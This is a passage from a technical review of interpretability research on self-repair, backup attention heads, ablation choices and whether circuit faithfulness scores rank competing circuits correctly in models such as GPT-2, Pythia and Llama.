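McGrath and colleagues looked for self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played professionally. For each prompt, they ablated whole attention or MLP layers, one at a time, at the last token. They compared the resulting fall in the top token's logit (the total effect) with the layer's direct contribution to that logit before ablation (the direct effect).

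For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger. To find out why, the team measured how much each later layer contributed to the answer before and after the ablation. In one example, after they ablated the attention heads of layer 18, those of layer 20 contributed much more to the answer, while other attention layers hardly changed. Several MLP layers that had been suppressing the answer suppressed it less.

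The compensatory effect is the sum of these later changes. When a middle layer was ablated, it restored about 70% of the loss, so ablating a layer that directly added 1 logit to the answer lowered the output by only about 0.3. The comparison means little for very early layers, because they write almost nothing directly to the output, and very late layers have few layers after them that could compensate.

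McGrath and colleagues also report that compensation explained 92% of the variance at layer 23 of 32. This means the response was highly predictable from the direct effect, not that it restored 92% of the loss. The figure is also weak evidence that other attention layers took over, because almost all of the response at layer 23 came from MLP layers erasing less.

We can't distinguish erasure from self-repair by the compensatory effect alone. In the earlier toy model, where y = x + f and x normally equals the input u, setting x to 0 raises f by u in both cases. Under erasure, f goes from −u to 0 and stops opposing the answer, while under self-repair it goes from 0 to u and starts supplying the answer.

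*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example of partial erasure, in which f = −0.7x. When x = u, the output is 0.3u before the ablation and 0 after it. By the usual accounting, the model has repaired 70% of the damage, even though none of the output remains. The total effect is the right measure here because x's net contribution was only 0.3u, and the direct effect overstates its importance.

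So erasure can explain a small loss, but it can't produce the answer. Any support for the answer that remains after the ablation comes from components that were already writing towards it or have begun to. Before the ablation, the backup heads on the name task already supported "Mary" weakly, and afterwards they supported it much more strongly.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic intervention, and a set of factual prompts is a narrow test. Rushing and Nanda therefore resample-ablated single heads on ordinary text. For Pythia-1B they used one million tokens from the Pile, the dataset that its developers trained it on. Their measure of self-repair is

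self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head writes 0.5 towards the right token and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The formula counts anything that closes the gap, whatever the cause.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in the later layers of every model they tried, from GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M up to Llama-7B. It was incomplete on average but varied enormously between tokens, and sometimes it exceeded the head's whole direct effect, so the model did better without the head. Some heads in Pythia-410M had large direct effects that had no clear relation to the damage from ablating them. Rushing and Nanda conclude that no simple rule, such as "late heads are 70% repaired", can be right, and that a single mechanism is unlikely.

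They are not very worried about what this means for circuit discovery. A discovery method mainly has to decide whether a component matters, and a few components matter much more than the rest. Those few should stay near the top of the ranking even if self-repair hides a large part of their effect.

That reasoning helps less near the cut-off. A head that writes 1 logit and is 70% repaired has a total effect of 0.3 logits, so it ranks below an unrepaired head that writes 0.4. Rushing and Nanda accept that components near the cut-off can end up on the wrong side of it, and that repair can be complete on narrow tasks. In the name task, which is close to such a case, ablation most hides the importance of the heads with the largest direct effects.

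### Repair by normalisation

Some repair needs no later component. Before a transformer converts the residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's norm. GPT-2 and Pythia do this with LayerNorm, and Llama uses the similar RMSNorm. If an ablation reduces the stream's norm, S gets smaller and everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the logits.

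Rushing and Nanda derive the size of this effect for a head with nothing downstream except the normalisation. Let r be the final stream and L the direction that raises the correct token's logit, with the fixed parts of the normalisation folded into L. Then

logit = (r · L) / S.

The ablation changes the stream by ΔH and the divisor from S to S′, so

new logit = (r · L + ΔH · L) / S′.

The change in the head's direct effect, measured at the original scale, is ΔDE = (ΔH · L) / S. Substituting it in and subtracting the old logit gives

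Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE.

Suppose the logit is 10, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.3, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.3) = −0.306. The logit therefore falls by about 0.11 instead of 0.3, so a 2% change in scale offsets almost two thirds of the head's direct effect.

S usually shrinks because a head that strongly predicts the right token often writes in the same direction as much of the rest of the stream, so removing its output makes the stream shorter. Rushing and Nanda measured S/S′ for one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head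 had been supporting that token. In Pythia, attention and MLP layers at the same depth run in parallel, so only the normalisation could have caused this.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation contributes around 30% overall, but they treat this as a sign that the mechanism exists and say it shouldn't be taken as a precise estimate. Their list of key findings gives the figure as a share of self-repair, but they measured it as a share of the head's direct effect. If a model repaired 60% of the direct effect and normalisation supplied 30 of those 60 percentage points, normalisation would account for half of the self-repair. The figure also covers only the top 2% of tokens, and they capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to keep extreme values from dominating the average.

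On the name task, the final normalisation can explain little of the self-repair. In the figures from Gong and colleagues, the name movers write 2.52 of a logit difference of 2.57, so ablating them would leave 0.05 if nothing else responded. The model kept 2.29. Rescaling would have to enlarge the remainder more than 40 times to produce that, and measured changes in scale are typically a few percent. Rescaling also multiplies every mean-centred logit by the same factor, so it can't turn a wrong top answer into a right one.

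Adding this source of repair to a reference circuit would not be useful, because it can respond to the ablation of almost any component. The remedy is to change the intervention. Rushing and Nanda suggest holding the normalisation factor at its original value, or at least avoiding zero ablation, which disturbs that factor most.

### Components that stop suppressing

Erasure, by contrast, comes from identifiable parts of the model. Rushing and Nanda call the reduction of erasure after an ablation anti-erasure, and they traced it to individual MLP neurons. They ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and selected the tokens where that layer repaired the most. On most of these tokens, the neuron that contributed most to the repair wrote against the right answer before the ablation and did so less strongly afterward. The layer as a whole usually wrote strongly in favour of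 the right answer, so the erasure would not have been visible in a study of whole layers.

A few neurons can contribute substantially to self-repair. On more than 40% of the tokens tested in Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last layer made up for at least a tenth of the ablated head's direct effect, even though each MLP layer has 11,008 neurons. The neurons responsible vary with the prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens. Roughly 40% of the neurons in the last layer also changed slightly, in ways that mostly cancelled out.

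A fixed list of erasure neurons would therefore be hard to write for a model's behaviour in general. The list may be more stable on a narrow task, since Rushing and Nanda noticed that the same neurons often repair several tokens within one prompt. A reference that treats each MLP layer as a single unit avoids this problem, but it doesn't show the erasure separately from the layer's positive net contribution.

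Attention heads can do the same job more consistently. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-2 small's head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers, on the model's general training text. They found that the head's main role is to respond when earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the prompt. It attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the token's logit, which keeps the model from being overconfident about copying.

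On the name task, that token is "Mary". Ablating the name movers weakens the prediction, so the head attends less to "Mary" and lowers its logit by less. McDougall and colleagues estimate that copy suppression accounts for 39% of the self-repair on this task. This is consistent with Gong and colleagues' finding that heads outside the backup group provided about half of the compensation.

Copy suppression affects the undamaged model's output on ordinary prompts. A reference circuit should therefore include it, as Wang and colleagues' circuit does, even if the circuit is only meant to describe those prompts. Copy suppression serves another purpose, and repair is a side effect that doesn't require the head to detect damage.

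### Every ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* extends this explanation to self-repair in general. It argues that the components that seem to compensate were already opposing the ablated component in proportion to its signal, so weakening the signal only weakens their opposition.

Testing this requires changing the signal gradually. The study uses pairs of prompts with opposite answers, such as a true statement and a false one that differ only in the fact they assert. Suppose a neuron's activation is a on one prompt and a′ on its partner, and let m be the midpoint. Replacing the activation with any value v then corresponds to a dose

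λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a).

At λ = 1 the neuron is undamaged, at 0 it no longer distinguishes the two prompts, and at −1 it carries the signal for the opposite answer.

Ordinary ablation can give almost any value of λ. If a is 3 and a′ is 1, the midpoint is 2, and zero ablation gives λ = 2(2 − 0)/(1 − 3) = −2. This reverses the signal, twice as strongly as switching to the other prompt would, instead of removing it. Mean ablation with a mean of 2 gives λ = 0 for this pair. For a pair with activations of 2.5 and 2.3, the same replacement gives −4, because the difference between the prompts is so small. On the name task, mean ablation of the name movers gave an average λ near 0, but the λ for head 9.6 was outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of the prompt pairs.

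An ablation can make a suppressor look like a backup by reversing the signal it responds to. Suppose the ablation happens to make the name movers favour "John". A head that suppresses whatever the model predicts will now lower the logit for "John", which raises the logit difference for "Mary". The head seems to have taken over the task, but it is applying the same rule as before.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* looked for such behaviour in four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on whether the model answered "true" or "false". The study varied the dose on these neurons and measured the contribution of later units, mostly other neurons. It fitted each contribution with a straight line,

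E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the dosed neurons and γ is the strength and direction of the response. A unit with negative γ is a counterweight, because it supports the answer more as the dosed signal weakens.

Of 81 later units, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. One neuron in Gemma contributed −1.42 to the right answer on true statements in the undamaged model and +0.47 when the dosed neurons carried the opposite signal. A straight line between these points puts its contribution at about −0.5 when the signal is absent, so it would still oppose the right answer then and would begin to support it only once the signal is partly reversed.

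The shape of the response is evidence against a backup that switches on abruptly. Such a unit's response would stay flat until the signal fell below some level and then rise. The study fitted lines to the responses at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½, where the typical error was 9% of a unit's whole range of response. According to the study, this shows that the response is smooth but doesn't prove that a straight line is the best curve.

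A dormant backup can also produce a straight line. With own = 3 and γ = −3, a unit contributes 0 when the model is undamaged and 3 when the signal is absent, like component B in the two-path example, except that it takes over gradually. Its negative slope would classify it as a counterweight, although it opposes nothing in the undamaged model. To distinguish it from a true suppressor, we need to measure its contribution at λ = 1, the same check that separates erasure from self-repair in the toy model.

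The study also covers only one kind of question in the larger models, and it selected later units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ for other questions or units.

### Backups that respond, and backups that don't

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* applied the same method to GPT-2 small's circuit for names. It exchanged the outputs of name mover heads 9.6 and 9.9 between sentences with the two names swapped, and measured ten heads in later layers.

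| Head | Role | γ |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 (not reliable) |
| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 (not reliable) |

The table leaves out name mover 10.0, negative name mover 11.10 and head 11.6 (labelled a backup in the study but absent from Wang and colleagues' list). Head 10.7 responds seven times as strongly as any other head. Among the backups, the strongest responses come from heads that attend to both names or attend more to the wrong one. The three backups that behave most like name movers in the undamaged model (10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) barely respond.

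Head 11.10's response was curved at first, but it became almost straight and nearly four times as steep when the study also fixed the output of 10.7. Head 11.10 evidently receives the name movers' signal largely through 10.7, so its share of the repair depends on what 10.7 is doing.

The study also calculated, from the weights alone, how strongly the name movers' output should affect each later head. The heads that responded most were those whose query, which determines what a head attends to, could be most affected by that output (correlation 0.82). The heads' other inputs showed no such relation. The sample was only ten heads, but the result is what copy suppression predicts, since a suppressor has to attend to the token that the model currently rates most likely.

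The flat response of head 10.6 is puzzling because its output tripled when Gong and colleagues removed all three name movers. The third name mover is in the same layer as 10.6 and can't affect it, so in both studies 10.6 could react only to changes in 9.6 and 9.9. But Gong and colleagues set the heads to zero and recorded what 10.6 writes directly to the output, while the dose experiment swapped the name signal and recorded 10.6's total effect. One possible explanation is that 10.6 responds to losing something the name movers write on every prompt, and not to losing the information about which name is right. If so, at least part of its takeover would be a product of zero ablation.

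A similar contrast appears in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), a study of why compression does more damage to larger language models. The study removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. As it removed more heads, the backup response grew and copy suppression weakened, almost vanishing by the tenth. The study then left the retrieval heads on but removed their direct contribution from the inputs of selected later heads. Copy-suppressing heads still suppressed less, but backup heads, which had written more after the full ablation, wrote about as much as in the intact model or slightly less.

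So the suppressors react to what the removed heads write, but the backups need some other change that comes with a full ablation. That change could be an artefact, such as an unusual scale or a missing constant. It could equally be a real signal that reaches the backups through an intermediate component, a route the cut would have left intact.

### Why would a model repair itself?

If takeover heads are part of the mechanism, something in training should favor them. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, which would reward a model for having substitutes. Dropout can't be necessary for self-repair, since the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still repaired itself, but it could increase the number of backups in models trained with it.

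One fine-tuning result might fit this idea. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) trained a model further on the name task and found that the self-repair of name mover 9.9 grew steadily and then shifted abruptly. It suggests that dropout and a growing number of backup heads are responsible, but didn't test either. Stronger copy suppression could produce the same curve, because the measure combines all kinds of repair.

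McGrath and colleagues conjecture another reason for self-repair, which they call natural dropout. If updates during training occasionally break a component, a model with substitutes would lose less performance each time. This could explain why a model would use parameters on substitutes even though nobody ablates it in normal use. None of the experiments described here test this idea.

Repair in GPT-2 small doesn't appear everywhere a failure would do serious damage, which counts against both explanations, since they treat repair as protection. In Gong and colleagues' tests, removing the induction heads or the S-inhibition heads did far more damage than removing the name movers. Rushing and Nanda have the impression that previous token and induction heads aren't repaired, though their main measure is a poor test of this because such heads write little directly to the output.

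Their preferred explanation, which they call speculative, is iterative inference. On this account, the residual stream carries a draft of the answer, which each layer revises. Several heads in different layers can perform the same task. The earliest one performs it and writes a signal that it is done, so the later ones don't repeat it. If the early head is ablated, the signal that the task is needed stays in the stream, and a later head performs it.

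There is some evidence that self-repair is part of the mechanism. Rushing and Nanda added a head's output to its own input and found that some heads, such as 21.1 in GPT-2 medium, then wrote less, in proportion to how much was added. This would be expected if the output includes a signal that the job is done, although other heads wrote more when given their own output. In GPT-2 small, the backup name movers also move names on some ordinary text with no ablation. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to move names.

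This last experiment is itself a large ablation, because replacing the later stream with the earlier one has the same effect as zeroing every head and MLP layer in between. The observation on ordinary text is better evidence because it was made without intervening on the model.

Iterative inference also explains why repair is most visible among heads that write the answer, since earlier steps such as S-inhibition depend on a sequence that a later layer can't easily restart. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that layers reduce the effect of the layer just before them, which is consistent with this account. But it is also consistent with copy suppression, which doesn't need a signal that a task is complete. Reducing an overconfident prediction is useful on ordinary text, and this alone would produce some repair after an ablation.

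### What to list and what to control

Suppressors belong in the reference under any of these explanations, because they change the output of the undamaged model. It would also help to record their sign, because a discovery method that looks only for components that raise the right answer will miss them, and its low recall would then reflect its search criterion.

Normalisation and badly chosen doses require a better intervention. Holding the final normalisation scale fixed removes the repair that comes from rescaling. Replacing a component's activations with those from a matched prompt keeps the dose known and preserves whatever the component writes on every prompt. If a backup responds under zero ablation but not under these conditions, a reference for the normal mechanism shouldn't include it, and a necessity test based on zero ablation scores a circuit that omits it too low.

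The existing results conflict for backup heads like 10.6. A first step would be to repeat the experiment, ablating 9.6 and 9.9 by zeroing and then by swapping, and to measure what 10.6 writes directly in the same way each time. If that output grows only after zeroing, the loss of the name signal isn't the cause.

Researchers could also test this without ablation, by checking whether a backup head writes more on ordinary prompts where the name movers write less. The prompts would have to match in other respects, especially in how strongly the S-inhibition heads signal the repeated name, because a difficult prompt could weaken all the heads at once. If the backup's output rises as the name movers' output falls, and at about the same rate as under a mild ablation, the takeover is part of the model's normal operation and the reference should include it. If the backup responds only to ablation,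 it doesn't help explain an ordinary answer, though it can still matter to someone who plans to remove the name movers.

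## Does faithfulness rank competing circuits correctly?

Judging circuits by faithfulness works only if the better of two circuits gets the higher score. Discovery methods such as ACDC use this kind of score to decide which edges to keep, and researchers use it again to choose among the resulting circuits. If the score often favours the worse circuit, a better search method won't help much, because researchers will discard some of the good circuits it finds.

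A score can depend heavily on the ablation and still rank circuits correctly. If switching from mean to resample ablation lowered every circuit's faithfulness by 20 points, the ranking would stay the same. Sensitivity to the ablation counts against the second view only if the ranking changes too.

### One circuit, many scores

In a 2024 study, Miller and colleagues retested the circuit that Wang and colleagues had published for the name task. Wang and colleagues got a faithfulness score of 87% by ablating whole heads, which leaves some connections outside the circuit active. When Miller and colleagues ablated the edges outside the circuit instead, the median score was well over 100%.

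Smaller choices also affected the scores. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token position lowered them too. Scores were higher when the correct name came second in the sentence and when the mean used for ablation was computed over more prompts. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so an average of 87% is a poor guide to the score on any one prompt.

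Such differences arise partly because the replacement activations can themselves encode an answer. Miller and colleagues also tested a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the entire model left accuracy at about 33%, the level expected from guessing. Resample ablation, using activations from an athlete in a different sport, lowered it to 0%.

They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. On the name task, a circuit tested with zero ablation must include the components that carry the information that a name should come next. Mean ablation over similar sentences supplies that information, so the circuit can leave those components out.

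The choice of ablation also affects structural scores. On Conmy and colleagues' compiled models, ACDC did badly with resample ablation because the reference circuits had been defined using zero ablation. One reference, for example, includes an edge that carries only position information, which resampling leaves unchanged. When Miller and colleagues redefined the references to match resample ablation, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly, as did two other methods once they also searched over edges.

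Later studies agree that these choices matter. One example is the source-level inflation that Bayat Makou and colleagues found. Another comes from *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026), which retested Wang and colleagues' circuit. The circuit's faithfulness ratio, ideally 1, was 0.956 under mean ablation, 0.644 under resample ablation, and 0.906 with replacement values trained to keep the output close to the model's. On the same task, circuits from Edge Pruning scored 1.486 under mean ablation and 1.002 under resample ablation. The published circuit is therefore more faithful than Edge Pruning's circuits under mean ablation, but less faithful under resample ablation.

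### A contest between circuits of equal size

Zhang and colleagues compared circuits of different sizes, which makes it hard to say which should rank higher. Geng and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only circuits of the same size. They used four language-model tasks (names, year comparison, Python documentation and acronyms) and ten InterpBench models, which have built-in circuits.

They started from each reference circuit, removed some of its parts and added the same number from outside it. The edits ranged from a single part to 75% of the circuit, with up to 30 random versions of each. They then measured two things:

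- Validation faithfulness: on 100 prompts, how close the circuit's output distribution is to the model's, measured by KL divergence.
- Held-out agreement: on 100 other prompts, how often the circuit gives the same answer as the intact model, including its mistakes. They ran each prompt three times, with replacement activations from a different prompt each time.

On the year task, the second measure instead counts how often the circuit gives a valid later year. An ablation misranks a pair of edited circuits when validation faithfulness is better for the circuit that does worse on the held-out measure. The table gives the share of pairs that each ablation misranked.

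| Task | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Year comparison | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |
| Ten InterpBench models (range) | 0.7–16.3% | 1.1–21.6% | 8.4–70.2% |

Ranking circuits at random would misrank about half the pairs. Scoring them with zero ablation does no better on the year task, and it misranks about 70% of pairs on two InterpBench models.

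No simple rule predicts when faithfulness will misrank circuits. When Geng and colleagues compared edited circuits with the reference circuit for the name task, faithfulness misranked 33.9% of the pairs under mean ablation and 3.9% under zero ablation. Under mean ablation, it misranked 2 of 30 circuits with a single edit, 25 of 30 with 5% of their edges replaced, and none with half replaced.

Changing the formula doesn't solve the misranking problem either. On the year task under zero ablation, scoring by logit difference lowers the misranking rate from 53.4% to 24.6%, but on the name task it raises the rate from 19.5% to 78.7%. In this study, the logit difference score increases with the margin for the right answer, even when that margin exceeds the model's own, so a circuit can score higher because it behaves less like the model.

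Random edits produce some circuits that nobody would publish, so Geng and colleagues also tested real discovery methods. They ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP (which learns a mask over edges) 30 times on each task and cut every resulting circuit to the size of the reference circuit. On the language-model tasks, resample ablation misranked 15.9% of pairs from EAP, 24.4% from EAP-IG, 20.6% from ACDC and 13.2% from Edge-SP.

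These rates are higher than for the edited circuits, probably because EAP-IG's circuits are harder to tell apart. They averaged 98.1% on the name task and 99.7% on the year task. Under resample ablation, the median loss from choosing the wrong circuit was 0.67 percentage points, or two answers out of 300. Since the two measures come from different sets of 100 prompts, chance alone could produce many reversals of that size.

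The figures below, calculated from Geng and colleagues' counts, therefore show the larger mistakes separately. The first number is the share of all pairs that the score misranked, and the number in brackets is the share where the misranking led to a loss of at least 5 percentage points.

| Circuits compared | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, language models | 5.7% (0.7%) | 15.5% (5.9%) | 32.1% (21.0%) |
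| Edited, InterpBench | 3.1% (0.7%) | 6.0% (2.2%) | 33.2% (23.2%) |
| Discovered, language models | 18.0% (0.7%) | 27.6% (2.6%) | 41.2% (9.5%) |
| Discovered, InterpBench | 8.7% (under 0.1%) | 12.0% (0.2%) | 28.9% (2.0%) |

Faithfulness measured with resample ablation often misranks circuits of similar quality, but it rarely ranks a much worse circuit above a better one. When measured with zero ablation, faithfulness is a poor way to choose a circuit.

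### How an ablation changes what a circuit computes

Geng and colleagues attribute the problem to context distortion. The components we keep still read some of the outputs we replace, so their own outputs may change. The faithfulness score therefore partly measures how well a circuit tolerates the replacements.

A small model shows how this can reverse a ranking. Component P writes 3 when the prompt contains a clue and 0 otherwise, and component N always writes 2. Component H computes ReLU(P + N − 2), and component G writes 2 whenever P writes 3. The model's logit difference is H + G, which is 5 when the clue is present. We can compare the circuits {P, H} and {P, G} on a prompt with the clue, using replacement activations from a prompt without it.

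| Ablation | {P, H} | {P, G} |
|---|---|---|
| Resample (N stays at 2) | 3 | 2 |
| Zero (N becomes 0) | 1 | 2 |

{P, H} ranks higher under resample ablation because it recovers more of the model's logit difference. Zero ablation removes the constant that H relies on, so H falls from 3 to 1 and {P, G} ranks higher. Resample ablation is safe here only because N writes the same value on every prompt. If N's output varied, the replacement value could be wrong for the prompt being tested, even though it came from a real prompt.

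This model has no redundancy. The contributions of H and G add up, so removing either one subtracts exactly what it contributed. The reverse is true of the earlier model with two active paths, which has redundancy but no context distortion. Ablating B there doesn't change what A receives, so A computes the same thing as before, and {A} gets a perfect score even though it leaves out B.

The two problems occur together when the backup is dormant. {B} then gets a perfect score only because the context was altered, and faithfulness can't distinguish it from {A}. If we restore A's normal signal only on the connection from A to B, B goes back to 0 and {B} produces nothing, while {A} still produces 3. If we instead restored the signal on A's connection to the output, {B} would be credited with an answer that A produced.

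The choice of ablation also determines how much a partial backup helps. Suppose a circuit includes a later unit but omits the heads it responds to, and the unit contributes 0.5 − λ to the logit difference, where λ is the dose on the scale from *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. The unit contributes 0.5 if the ablation removes the heads' signal (λ = 0) and 1.5 if it replaces the signal with one from a prompt with the opposite answer (λ = −1). A rival that always contributes 1 would score higher under the first ablation and lower under the second.

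It can be hard to tell which problem caused a high score. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of how language models adapt to low-resource languages, tested a group of heads in Llama-3B that preserved much of the model's accuracy when the other heads were set to zero. Removing that group did much less damage than removing the circuit the study had found. The study suggests that either other heads could do the same work or zeroing them removed interference.

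### Restoring the missing signals

If context distortion causes misranking, restoring some of the circuits' normal inputs should correct it. Geng and colleagues chose 100 misranked pairs of circuits from the discovery methods, half misranked under resample ablation and a quarter each under mean and zero ablation. Each pair had to have a held-out gap of at least 0.5 points, and the worse circuit had to have the higher faithfulness score on both sets of prompts.

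For each pair, they randomly selected some of the components that receive replaced signals and restored those signals to their values in the intact model. They made ten selections at each of five sizes, from 80% of these components down to 5%. A selection counted as a repair only if it corrected the ranking on both the validation prompts and the held-out prompts.

They repaired 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 from resample ablation. A selection at the 5% level was enough in 60 cases, and it typically restored the inputs of just one component.

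This is good evidence that the replaced signals affect the ranking, but weaker evidence that they caused the original mistake. With up to 50 attempts per pair, the search can find even rare reversals. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of reversing the ranking on both sets of prompts, at least one of 50 would succeed more than 99% of the time. Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls. One useful control would be the same search on pairs that faithfulness had ranked correctly. If restoring signals reversed those rankings just as often, the experiment would show only that close rankings are easy to reverse. Geng and colleagues also point out that the restored signals may carry information the circuit couldn't compute itself.

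### The yardstick is also an ablation test

Geng and colleagues measure held-out agreement under resample ablation, so their test of zero ablation compares one ablation with another. The 53.4% on the year task shows that the two ablations rank the circuits very differently, but it doesn't show which ranking is right. A researcher who used zero ablation for the held-out test could blame resample ablation for much of the same disagreement. By Miller and colleagues' argument, both rankings could be right, each for a different task.

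Researchers also disagree about whether resample ablation should be used to judge circuits. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that good scores were easier to get with activation patching, another name for resample ablation, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying. Mean ablation gave much more complete circuits.

The InterpBench models provide a partial check, because their circuits are known without any ablation. In one of them, zero ablation wrongly scored all 30 of the most heavily edited circuits above the built-in one, although the edited circuits matched the model's answers only 11% of the time on average. Resample ablation misranked only 50 of 1,769 comparisons with a built-in circuit, and none of those errors was as large as 5 points. But Gupta and colleagues trained these models by swapping activations between inputs, which resembles resample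 ablation, and not by setting activations to zero.

Held-out agreement also depends almost entirely on prompts that the model gets right. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small made 225 errors on 26,000 name prompts, so a sample of 100 would contain about one error. Under mean ablation, the circuits they tested gave the model's answer on at least 97.3% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Adding selected heads at particular token positions to the published circuit raised its agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered its agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points. A circuit can therefore score almost perfectly on Geng and colleagues' measure and still lack the parts behind the model's mistakes.

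This study and the one on misranking share several authors, so the two are not independent. Other groups have confirmed that scores depend on the ablation, but the misranking rates come from a single study.

### Known mechanisms with deliberate backups

A better test would use models with a known main path and a deliberately planted backup. No one seems to have published such a model. Conmy and colleagues' OR gate has two active paths but no dormant one, and Gupta and colleagues trained the InterpBench models in a way that discourages backups.

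In the closest work, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four pretrained models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit measures how strongly an MLP layer's input points in a chosen direction, and it fires only when that value exceeds its maximum across the test prompts. The pathways are therefore inactive in normal use, but an intervention can activate them. Switching them off afterwards shows whether the intervention's success depended on them.

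*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that interventions often push activations outside their natural distribution and can activate hidden pathways. Liu and Chen followed up on this work and showed that optimization makes the problem worse. They used distributed alignment search, which learns which direction in a model's activations to swap between prompts. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", they trained it on models whose planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. The pathways then supplied most of the margin in 81% to 100% of the successful swaps. Methods that learn a circuit by training a mask could have the same problem, since they also optimize for success under intervention.

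Such pathways may be rare in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. But the share was about 30% in one test of subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, where Liu and Chen barred the search from using the directions that normally carry the answer. This check can also miss a pathway whose neurons each stay within their normal range.

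The planted units aren't backups, because they respond to unusual activations rather than to the loss of a particular component. Liu and Chen also tested single interventions and didn't score circuits. But researchers could combine their approach with InterpBench by training a model with a main path A and a dormant backup B of the same size. They could then compare circuits that contain A, B or half of each under all three ablations. The model's design would determine the correct ranking, so no ablation would be needed to establish it.

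If the goal is to describe the undamaged model, the circuit with A should score higher than the circuit with B. If the circuit with B ties or scores higher, researchers could restore A's signal to B alone. If the score of B's circuit then collapses, it came from context distortion. In a second model where both paths are always active, the same restoration should leave the tie in place, because B is active there even when A is intact. Researchers could also vary what activates the backup. One version of B could respond when A's information about the answer disappears, and another when A stops writing a constant. Only zero ablation should activate the second version, so comparing its scores under different ablations would show how much they depend on the ablation method.

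## Can dormant backups be found and tested?

Without a model that has a planted backup, researchers have to test search methods on backups already found in ordinary models, which in practice means the eight backup name movers in GPT-2 small. These heads are few and only partly dormant, but they are enough to show that some common methods miss backups almost completely. This matters most for the first view, because requiring circuits to include their backups is of little use if nobody can find them.

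### What the undamaged model can hide

Gong and colleagues prove that studying the undamaged model more closely doesn't always help identify backups. They construct a model containing a backup b and an irrelevant component n. The two have the same activation, the same gradient of the output with respect to that activation, and the same effect when ablated alone, but they behave differently once the primary set is removed.

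The model's logits are

base + [q + (1 − q)·b]·w,

where w is the push towards the right answer, q is 1 while the primary set works and 0 after its removal, and b is the backup's activation. The irrelevant component n doesn't appear in the formula. Both candidates have an activation of 1.

When q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is, so ablating b changes nothing and its gradient, (1 − q)·w, is zero. The same is true of n, and any score based on these records must therefore be the same for both. When q drops to 0, the bracket equals b and the backup supplies the whole answer. Ablating it then removes w, while ablating n still does nothing.

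The proof shows that such a pair can exist, but it doesn't show that real backups are this well hidden. It also doesn't rule out finding b with other kinds of evidence. Someone who could read the formula from the weights would find b immediately. A denoising search would find it too, because restoring b in a run where q and b are both 0 brings back the answer.

The bracket can also be written q + b − qb, which is symmetric in q and b. It is an OR gate with both inputs on, so in Mueller's terms the example is overdetermination, not preemption. Ablating the primary set alone has no effect on the output either. The blind spot therefore covers redundant paths in general, including those that are active before any ablation.

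### Measuring growth after a removal

The remedy that Gong and colleagues propose, conditional co-ablation, measures each head's ablation effect twice, with the primary set on and with it off. The score is the growth,

E(effect with the primary set off) − E(effect with it on),

where E is the size of the change in the model's output. E is a variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the undamaged model gives each token. Likely tokens therefore count most, and adding the same amount to every logit counts for nothing, as it should, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

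If only two answers are possible, E is proportional to the square of the change in the logit difference. Suppose the primary set is a single component, A, and ablating four other components lowers the logit difference by the amounts below.

| Component | Effect with A on | Effect with A off | Square with A off | Growth in the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup for A | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 1.40 |
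| Works independently of A | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0 |
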